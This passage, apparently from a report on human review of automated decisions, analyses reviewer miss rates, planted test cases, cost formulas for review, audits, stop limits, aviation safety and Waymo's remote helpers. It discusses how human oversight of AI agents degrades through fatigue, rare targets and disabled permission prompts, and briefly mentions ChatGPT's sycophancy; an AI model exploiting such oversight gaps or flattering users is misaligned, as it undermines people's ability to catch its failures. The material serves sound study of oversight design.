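| Two, misses independent | 811 | 226 |
| Two, half of the misses impossible for either to find | 734 | 213 |
| Two, all misses shared | 624 | 121 |

In every row with two reviewers, the operator needs 110 people instead of 55.

Li and colleagues asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice. When the letters were clear, almost all misses were random, and a second look would have caught most of them. When some letters were faint against a noisy background, people tended to miss the same faint ones again. A different person might miss different letters, so the study does not directly measure how much a second reviewer would help.

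Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second person helps. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers together did no better than the stronger searcher alone, because they tended to miss the same targets. Other researchers have found that a second search does help, and some breast screening programmes have two doctors read each scan. A second reviewer is most likely to be worthwhile when the first misses things through lapses of attention. In hard-to-judge cases, a reviewer with different training or more information would probably add more than another person looking at the same screen.

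### Planted test cases

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with planted images. Software adds a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. The scores show who needs more training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, investigated whether planted cases also help people find real targets.

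In the first experiment, students searched 250 displays for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. The researchers planted 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and told the students after each one where it was. This helped the students find more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false reports. In the second experiment, the students searched for both T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. A third experiment tracked the students' eyes. They looked earlier at items that resembled the letter planted most often, but did not inspect more items in total. The share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

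Planted cases should therefore help people catch known kinds of failure in the example service, as long as the cases are varied and the operator adds new kinds as they are discovered. They probably would not have helped anyone notice the sycophancy in ChatGPT, because nobody was testing for it.

Chen and Howe found less benefit when they compared planting cases with adding a second reviewer, keeping the amount of work equal. In their more realistic experiment, people searched for blurred discs that resembled tumours. Planting cases made them report more of the real targets but also more false ones, and sensitivity was about the same as with two reviewers. The comparison is imprecise because only seven pairs of people took part in the two-reviewer condition, but an operator who plants cases should still check whether wrongful stops increase along with catches.

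Planted cases also measure the reviewers' miss rate, which is otherwise hard for an operator to find out. If each of the 55 reviewers received 10 planted failures among 200 cases a day, the operator would get 550 results a day. With a true miss rate of 30%, the standard error for one day's results would be about two percentage points. The test would take up 5% of the reviewers' time, and the operator would have to make sure that a missed planted failure never took effect.

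### Changing the reviewer's task

Researchers have tried other ways to help people find rare targets, mostly without much success. Becker and colleagues list experiments that made people wait before answering, split the display into two parts, or showed searchers which areas they had not yet looked at. None of these removed the rare-target effect. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target did remove it, but people then had to pick a suspect in every case, including the harmless ones. When researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the suspect was a real target, the effect came back.

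Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer should reduce anchoring. In prior review, an operator can easily do this by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. It is harder in exception review, because reviewers know that the software flagged every case in their queue. The operator could hide which cases were flagged by adding one random unflagged case for every flagged one, but this would double the work and reduce the share of failures from 8% to 4%, which could make the rare-target effect worse.

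Limiting reviewers' workload may also help, since Mackworth found that shorter watches and breaks improved performance. If the example service's reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 151 of the 891 failures at the early-session rate of 17%, and about 45 at the later rate of 5%. A limit might therefore triple the number of failures caught, but most would still get through. This would work only if breaks restored people's attention, which Anthropic did not test. A reviewer who has come to expect harmless requests after seeing 50 of them may still expect them after a break.

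Too many permission requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

People may pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They evidently engage with plans, but they may reject many of them only because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers people catch. A safe plan can also lead to a dangerous action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced developers who treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. If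 people approve only the plan, software still has to check that each action stays within the plan.

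## Deciding how much to review, and when

Reviewers who miss many failures can still be worth employing if each failure is costly and the cases they see are risky enough. Reviewing a case pays when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the case is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the harm, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the loss caused by the review, including the reviewer's time, any harm from the delay, and the good decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse.

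### The break-even point

Suppose a review at the example service costs $2, reviewers catch 70% of failures, and each failure costs someone $10,000. Review then saves more than it costs when q is above 2/(0.7 × 10,000), or about 1 in 3,500. For a use picked at random, q is one in a million, so reviewing all billion uses would cost $2 billion a day and avoid $7 million in losses. In the queue from the two filters, about 1 case in 12 is a failure. Reviewing its 10,891 cases costs about $22,000 a day and avoids about $6.2 million in losses.

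An average return of nearly 300 to 1 suggests that the operator should review more cases, but it doesn't show how many more. The operator should stop when reviewing another case would cost more than it saves. The table applies the same assumptions to the service's first detector alone, as the operator lowers its threshold and accepts more false alarms.

| Change in false alarm rate | Extra reviews a day | Extra failures flagged | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided |
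|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 9,129 | 129 | $18,000 | $903,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 90,080 | 80 | $180,000 | $560,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 900,035 | 35 | $1.8 million | $245,000 |

The last step costs more than it saves, so the best false alarm rate is around 1 in 10,000, which would take about 500 reviewers. But this assumes reviewers would still catch 70% of failures when failures made up 0.9% of the queue instead of 8%, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. If the catch rate fell below about 66%, the larger queue would be worse than the smaller one, because reviewers would miss failures they used to catch.

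Reviewers can also add errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule that includes the chance that an item is still wrong after review. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, reviewing an item that was less likely than that to be wrong makes things worse, even if the review is free. This is a serious danger in a very reliable service. If people reviewed all billion uses and wrongly reversed 1 in 10,000 good decisions, they would make about 100,000 new mistakes a day while preventing 700.

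How much to review also depends on whose losses the operator counts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes an extreme case. From October 2027, US states will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of their benefits under SNAP, the federal food-benefit programme, if overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of the benefits they issue. A large state just above that limit could save hundreds of millions of dollars by correcting a few more errors. A state just below it would avoid no charge by doing the same, although the corrections would matter just as much to the households there.

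### Irreversible harm, uneven losses and delay

L is smaller when somebody can fix the failure later, so appeals can replace some prior review. If customers notice 90% of failures and the operator can repair those for $200 each, the average loss falls from $10,000 to $1,180, and the break-even q rises to about 1 in 400.

If every failure caused a death, which no appeal could reverse, and the operator counted each death as a loss of $10 million, the break-even q would fall to 1 in 3.5 million. Reviewing all billion uses would then be worthwhile, because it would cost $2 billion a day and avoid $7 billion of loss. Filters would still be a far better use of the money, since reviewing the uses they flag would avoid $6.2 billion of loss for $22,000. Reviewing every remaining use to find the last 109 failures would cost $2 billion and avoid less than $0.8 billion of loss.

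In its guidance on AI agents, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, similarly lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine risk, along with their scope and the agent's autonomy. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should require human approval at significant checkpoints and regularly audit whether those approvals work.

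An average loss of $10,000 can also come from losses of very different sizes, such as when 999 of the day's failures cost $10 each and one costs $10 million. Reviewing a possible $10 failure then pays only when q is above 29%, while a q of 1 in 3.5 million is enough to justify reviewing a possible $10 million failure. Each day, the review team would have a 62% chance of catching the $10 million failure, and all its other catches together would save only about $6,000.

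An operator in this position should rank cases by q × L instead of by q alone. This is easy when the amount at stake is known in advance, as with a payment. If only 1 in 1,000 uses could lead to a $10 million loss, people could review all one million of those uses for $2 million a day and avoid $7 million in losses, even without a filter.

Holding cases for review delays everyone in the queue, including people whose cases are harmless, so the harm from waiting has to be weighed against the loss that review avoids. In the filtered queue, each review avoids $573 of loss on average. If waiting did $10,000 of harm to more than about 6% of the people in that queue, holding their cases would do more harm than good. In the larger queue with 500 reviewers, each review avoids only $66, so that threshold falls below 1%.

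When delay is dangerous, the operator can let the decision take effect while a person checks it, or make a safe temporary decision. For example, a pharmacist could give a patient three days' supply of a medicine while a doctor reviews the full prescription.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reviewed

The filters miss 109 of the example service's failures each day, among almost a billion unflagged uses. As before, the chance that a random sample of n uses contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the failure rate among the uses sampled. The table shows what an operator could expect from auditing 10,000 unflagged uses a day.

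| Failure rate among unflagged uses | Chance that one day's audit contains a failure | Average wait for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10 days |
| 1 in 9.2 million (the example service) | 0.1% | 2.5 years |

At $2 a case, the audit would cost about $18 million for each undetected failure it found, which is far too much if the purpose is to find single failures. Random audits are worth paying for because they can reveal common faults that the filters miss. A new fault in 1 in 10,000 uses would cause 100,000 failures a day. The audit would probably detect it within three days, and finding it one day sooner would avoid $1 billion in losses.

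To find rare failures, the operator has to sample where they are more likely to be. Of the 109 missed failures, 99 are among the roughly 990,000 cases that the first filter flagged and the second discarded. A daily sample of 10,000 from this group would contain one failure on average and cost $20,000. That rate of 1 in 10,000 is still below the break-even q of 1 in 3,500, but the reviews are a cheap way to measure how many failures the second filter misses. The operator can estimate the group's total by multiplying the number found by 99, because the sample covers 1 case in 99.

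The first filter missed the other 10 failures. A random sample of 10,000 uses a day would find one of them about every 27 years, and a sample concentrated on discarded cases would never find any. An operator should therefore keep part of the audit random, in case every filter misses a new kind of failure.

An audit can also reveal more than the original review if the auditor has more information. For SNAP, state administrators draw a random sample of households each month, and auditors interview them again and collect new evidence about their circumstances. The auditors can discover a job the applicant never mentioned, which a reviewer reading only the original file would probably miss.

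### Loosening review in stages

The break-even formula needs an estimate of q, but a new system has no record to estimate it from. Operators often review everything at first and reduce review as evidence accumulates, as Utah's prescribing pilots do. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the stages used by Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for prison, probation and parole staff. One of its tools transcribes officers' meetings and organises what people said.

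| Phase | Most meetings a week | What people review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Everything, within two working days |
| 2 | 50 | Everything, while an automated check runs alongside |
| 3 | 200 | 10%, including everything that the automated check flags |
| 4 | No limit | Everything flagged for an error, serious or not, and a sample of the rest |

Recidiviz counts an error as serious if it could lead to the wrong official response. For example, a note might say that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. The tool advances to the next phase only if its rates of serious and lesser errors are both below set limits, which get stricter at each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase.

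The limits on volume mean a bad tool can harm fewer people while evidence is thin, but they also slow the collection of evidence. At 20 meetings a week, reviewing 300 takes 15 weeks. By the rule of three, even finding no errors in those 300 would rule out only an error rate above 1%.

Lonkar proposes that software should work without review only if the upper confidence limit on the rate of each kind of critical error is below a level chosen in advance. Showing with 95% confidence that one kind occurs less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 error-free cases, and showing it for ten kinds at once takes about 5,300. Similar cases, such as invoices from the same supplier, each provide less evidence.

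Managers should decide whether to loosen review by counting the software's errors before anyone corrects them. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls it "masking" when reviewers' corrections make the software look better than it is. If software is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who saw only the finished work might remove the reviewers, and the error rate would rise from 10% to 33%.

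Increasing review should take less evidence than reducing it, because a week of unnecessary review usually does much less harm than a week of undetected failures. Review should increase when uncorrected errors rise, and also when the software changes, since the old version's good record may not carry over to the new one. Lonkar would require new tests after a change to the model, its instructions or the review threshold, and after a marked shift in the documents the model receives.

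A decline in reviewers' performance should also count. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how many planted faults reviewers catch, and comparing how often they overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. At the example service, reviewers who caught 70% of failures and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless cases would stop 7.6% of the queue. If they stopped only 2% of the queue while the failure rate stayed the same, they would be missing at least three-quarters of the failures. The way managers treat reviewers may cause such a decline. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overruling a machine should not harm the careers of reviewers whose managers measure their speed.

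### Automatic stop limits

People take minutes to notice a sudden fault and decide what to do. An operator can avoid that delay by setting a limit in advance at which the software stops itself. The example service's filters normally flag about 1.3 cases every ten seconds, so a limit of 15 flags within ten seconds would almost never be reached by chance if flags were independent. If a faulty update raised the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, the service would stop in about two seconds, after fewer than 20 failures. A supervisor who hesitated for five minutes would let about 3,500 failures through.

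If the filters caught one in ten of the new failures, this limit would probably still stop the service within a minute, but if they caught none, the service would keep running. The operator should therefore set other limits on figures that do not depend on the filters, such as complaints, refunds or the total value of payments sent. Knight Capital had no working limit on the total value of its orders.

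To detect slower faults, the operator needs to count flags over a longer period. If the failure rate doubled, flags would rise by only 8%, too little to detect in a ten-second window. Over a day the rise would be 891 flags, more than eight times the standard deviation if flags varied only by chance. In practice they will vary more than that, because traffic changes and failures share causes. The operator should therefore base the limit on past variation, because someone will soon be tempted to switch off a limit that stops a good service every week.

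The operator also has to decide what happens after a stop. Lonkar recommends returning to the last version that passed its tests, and holding doubtful cases or sending them to people instead of letting them through. Holding everything could be dangerous in a hospital, so staff there would need a manual procedure they had practised.

How much power someone needs to stop a system depends on their role. In an example from Gaube and colleagues about software that evaluates job applicants, the person assessing an applicant may ignore the software's evaluation, while the people who oversee the whole system or its compliance with the rules may switch the software off.

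### Testing the assumptions about reviewers

Several models published in 2026 try to calculate how much review a system needs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, to study the effect of thresholds and budgets separately. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much such an assumption can matter. Their method searches for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target.

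One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and any answer with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, however, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4, compared with 29.6% with Sonnet 5, whose confidence was a better guide to its errors.

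Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. When they chose thresholds that only just met the target, 46% passed the test. When they aimed five percentage points higher, 95% did. Similarly, a review policy that an operator adjusts until it looks good on past cases is likely to do worse on new ones.

No clinicians reviewed the answers in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. When they lowered this to 80%, the average share of cases sent for review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a person. With perfect reviewers, the average was 38.9%. The targets were also far less strict than the example service needs. Even a perfect record on the 375 test cases would rule out only failure rates above 0.8%.

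The decision to review at all is less sensitive to reviewers' accuracy. Srivastava and Sah imagine a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, with failures in 3% of them and a loss of $50,000 from each harmful one. Human review costs $100,000 a month and catches 85% of failures, which cuts the expected loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000. If reviewers caught only 70%, the remaining loss would double to $450,000, but review would still be worth its cost unless they caught fewer than about 22%. For the example service's filtered queue, that break-even rate is about 0.2%. An operator can therefore be confident that reviewing the queue is worthwhile and still be badly wrong about how many failures get through.

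These calculations also assume that reviewers catch the software's mistakes as well as they catch other mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that in breast screening, tumours that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. Reviewers may also copy the software. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where an AI had low confidence. Those who saw its two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

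*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models shared errors and copying separately, which is useful because they need different remedies. Hiding the software's answer at first may reduce copying, but it will not reveal a tumour that neither the reviewer nor the software can see. To find out how much their errors overlap, an operator can plant failures that the software is known to have missed and measure the reviewers' catch rate on those alone.

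Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops the assumption that reviewers stay equally accurate as their workload grows. In one simulation, a reviewer judges the first 25 cases perfectly, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions.

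The simulation shows that too much review can reduce safety if reviewers tire this quickly. It cannot show how much review is too much for real people, because Turan chose the rate at which reviewers' performance declines. Anthropic's testers also did worse later in their sessions, so a decline is plausible.

Assumptions matter just as much in models that compare ways of choosing cases. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of SNAP applications before payment and found that choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags for specific errors. The simulation assumes that checking one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. It also assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real ones. A correction therefore takes about 8 minutes on average with flags. Without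 them it takes 20 minutes, or longer if some of the files checked contain no errors. Much of the advantage follows from these inputs, although it persisted when Chohlas-Wood varied them widely. Nobody has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors as accurately as the simulation assumes.

Better software can also make review less effective. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis in which Bastani and Cachon found that keeping supervisors attentive costs more as AI becomes more accurate. Volume may grow at the same time. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half. An operator whose software improves should therefore remeasure d and c as well as q.

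## Airliners and driverless cars

Every large airliner carries at least two pilots, who can take over from the autopilot at any moment. Waymo's driverless taxis have no human driver on board. About 70 people on duty around the world respond to requests for guidance from about 3,000 cars. Waymo can manage with so few people partly because a car in difficulty can usually stop, whereas an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

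### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aircraft makers aim to keep each type of catastrophic system failure, such as a total loss of control, to about one per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for manufacturers, traces this number to the British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s and to the general British rules that followed.

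1. The officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the aircraft's own systems. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the probability of every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 types of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

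(1/1,000,000 × 10%) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The assumption of 100 failure types matters as much as the accident rate. If an aircraft had 500 of them, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause a catastrophe every 2 million hours on average.

Nobody can confirm such a low rate by test flying. By the rule of three, confirming it would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure. If an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, the world's airlines together fly about 97 million hours a year, so they would need about 31 years to complete the test.

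Engineers calculate how often a system will fail from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a pump fails once per million hours, and so does its backup, but nobody notices a broken backup until a mechanic tests it. If mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that the backup is already broken when the main pump fails is at most about 1 in 1,000. Both pumps are then out of action about once per billion hours. This safety calculation depends on the mechanics' routine checks. If the airline tested the backup only every 10,000 hours, the rate could be ten times higher.

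The multiplication works only if the two pumps fail independently. If one in 1,000 main pump failures also disabled the backup, for example because a burst pipe flooded both, that would add one double failure per billion hours. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look separately for shared causes such as fires, leaks, bird strikes and installation mistakes. It also forbids designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely. Meeting the number is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen, and the FAA says the number is not a goal for the accident rate.

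The accident rate also reflects weather, runways, maintenance and human mistakes. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. It counts expensive damage to an aircraft as well as deaths, and tail strikes on the runway were among the most common accidents. Eight accidents were fatal, killing 394 people on board, more than three-quarters of them in two crashes. Fatal accidents are so few that the rise from seven in 2024 could easily be chance. The trend is clearer over five-year periods, with fatal accidents falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

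Airlines have about as many accidents per flight as the example service has failures per use, but the service handles 38.7 million uses in under an hour.

### How much pilots contribute to safety

Pilots are part of the reason that system failures so rarely become accidents. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* (Barshi, 2025), a presentation by a NASA researcher, compares how often pilots help with how often people cause harm. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. Studies have implicated human error in up to 80% of accidents, which would be about 310. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, which would be about 48.8 million. That is about 157,000 malfunctions handled for every accident involving human error. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the American pilots' union ALPA,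 gives the same ratio and concludes that pilots "cause safety every day".

The ratio does not show how many crashes pilots prevent, because many malfunctions are minor and some flights would have landed safely even if the crew had done nothing. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, 2017) notes that there is little or no data on how many accidents crews avert.

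The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have caused an accident without the pilots' help, which seems very likely, pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. If it were one in 10,000, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, compared with the 310 involving human error. This would not prove that airliners will always need pilots, because the designers of a pilotless airliner would add software to handle many of the same malfunctions. But they would still have to replace work that accident statistics hardly record.

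Barshi prefers an even larger ratio, about 629,000 flights without an accident for every accident. This is weaker evidence because every safe flight counts as a human success, even if nothing went wrong on it.

The frequent malfunctions may also help explain why pilots do better than people who watch for rare errors. A pilot who makes 300 flights a year deals with a malfunction on about 60 of them and has other work to do on every flight. Barshi warns against designs that keep a "safety pilot" aboard only to step in when something rare goes wrong, because human attention is poorly suited to that role.

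### The 737 MAX

An aircraft maker may rely on pilots to deal with a failure if this does not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider what information the crew will have, how complicated the response is and how long it will take, but it does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. A safety calculation can therefore use precise failure rates for parts such as pumps while depending on judgement about whether pilots will respond correctly.

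Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, using a procedure they already knew. US accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the many alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off. The crews had to work out what was happening while several warnings were going off at once.

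The fault and the distraction had the same cause, so pilots were likely to perform worst when the software failed. In the review formula, d, the chance that a person catches the problem, was lower in the cases where Boeing relied on pilots to catch it. A simulator test in which the nose drops but everything else works normally would overestimate d.

In 2020, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries this out. An operator of any automated service could likewise write down how quickly its reviewers must react, then test them with all the alarms a real failure would trigger.

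### Flying with one pilot

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as today's practice. Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (June 2025) that it cannot currently be shown to be as safe.

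One problem is detecting that the lone pilot has fallen ill. A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average. A colleague can see sweating or closing eyes, hear an odd answer and ask a question. Sensors are not yet as good at this, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Software that looks for illogical commands may detect nothing for a long time, because a pilot in the cruise may have no commands to give.

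Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a full crew. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and people are poor judges of their own recovery. In the simulator, pilots were supposed to wait 15 minutes after waking before helping with decisions, but most found this difficult. Several called a fixed wait unrealistic, and a captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to wait before helping.

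The lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Unlike a second reviewer who only looks at the same screen again, a second pilot can question the first one's reasoning, share the work and take over if the first becomes ill.

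The researchers also considered toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, but the plan was to leave one pilot alone for up to 150 minutes.

The study does not prove that flying with one pilot during cruise would be less safe. Manufacturers had not shared details of some of the systems they planned, and the simulator experiments were limited. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just woken up, but that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. EASA requires evidence that safety would not fall, so uncertainty counts against the change. It plans to have new cockpit technology proven in normal two-pilot flying first. Any future decision to remove a pilot would then be based on experience from flights where the second pilot could still catch the technology's mistakes.

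### Incident reports and investigations

Pilots look after one flight at a time. Investigators and safety analysts look for problems that could affect other flights, and one finding can lead to changes in every aircraft of the same type.

Accidents alone provide too little data to show which safety improvements work. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that, when fatal accidents occur once in 10 million flights, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show in accident statistics. By then, airlines will have made thousands of other changes, so nobody can tell which one helped.

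The industry therefore collects information from flights that ended safely. Crews report their mistakes and near misses, analysts search flight recordings for events such as an approach that was too fast, and trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. These methods cover different failures. Crews can report confusion that doesn't show up in the flight data, and analysts can find a fast approach that the crew never noticed.

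Holbrook and colleagues argue that the aviation industry still learns too little from success. Pilots and controllers rarely report how they avoided trouble, because they consider it part of the job. Flight data alone cannot supply this information. Among more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published path, but the data did not show why the others deviated. Some pilots may have been avoiding storms, and an analyst who counted every deviation as an error would count those good decisions as mistakes. Operators of other services face the same difficulty when a reviewer overrules the software without recording a reason.

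Investigations also help only if somebody finishes and publishes them. According to IATA, governments completed reports in line with international rules for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate in 2025. Poor investigation may contribute to that rate, but a lack of money and trained staff could also cause both.

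IATA's safety audit of airlines is another form of system oversight. Airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55. Well-run airlines are probably more likely to join and pass, so the audit may not account for the whole difference.

### Remote helpers

Waymo has no equivalent of a pilot watching each trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

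Helpers do not watch the cars and wait for something to go wrong. The car's software contacts them when it finds a situation ambiguous. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo describes what happens next:

1. The system sends the request to a free helper with the right training.
2. The helper answers a question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle. This usually takes seconds.
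3. The car continues to make its own driving decisions while it waits, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.
4. If an answer does arrive, the software can accept or reject it.

Waymo's remote helpers cannot steer a moving car or brake to avoid a crash. Specially trained Waymo staff have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla's helpers have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

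This is a form of exception review in which the car selects the cases that people see. Helpers avoid the boredom of a long watch because they see only cars that have requested help. But a car may never request help if its software misinterprets a situation with high confidence. A person who takes several seconds to respond also can't prevent a collision that is one second away, so the software has to handle both kinds of cases alone.

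Helpers can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave it wrong information. Waymo and its competitors had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The software can therefore act on a helper's mistake instead of correcting it, though one case does not show how often this safeguard fails.

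All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often helpers step in. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests shows little about its software, because the cars resolve most of them alone, and that the details are trade secrets. But without that number, outsiders cannot work out how busy the helpers normally are or how large a surge in requests they could handle.

### The San Francisco power cut

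On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they coped fairly well at first. As the power cut continued into the evening, more and more cars asked for confirmation and overloaded the helpers.

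Cars then stopped in the road while waiting for answers. City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

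Waymo's hotline for emergency services, the backup for the helpers, failed at the same time. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually paused its ride service and had its cars pull over.

A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm a team that normally has time to spare. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds of a helper's time. The cars make 50 requests a minute and a team of 70 helpers can answer 140, so most helpers are free at any moment. If a power cut in one city made 1,000 of the cars need an answer after every two minutes of driving, the team would need about 217 helpers to prevent a queue. With 70, every car that asked for help would wait between six and seven minutes for an answer, including the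 2,000 cars in cities that still had power.

A manager who staffed for the average number of requests would not have been prepared for a power cut that led hundreds of cars to send the same request at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that the requests had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to give cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it removes some human checks at junctions where traffic is unusually confusing. Whether the change is safer depends on how often the helpers' answers prevented a mistake, which Waymo has not published.

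More helpers might not have solved the whole problem either. Some stranded cars were blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, and a helper who deals with one car at a time may not see which car has to move first. Firefighters and police had to move some of the cars, and Waymo's figure of 70 helpers does not include their work. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

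### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The comparison depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. In its February letter, which covered an earlier 127 million miles, Waymo compared its cars with people driving in the same areas. This is fairer than using a national average, because crash rates differ between a busy city and an empty rural road. The figures cover crashes involving a Waymo car, so a low rate also reflects how well the cars avoid other people's mistakes. The letter reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, while the 82% also includes minor injuries, so the lower figure does not mean that the cars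 have since become less safe.

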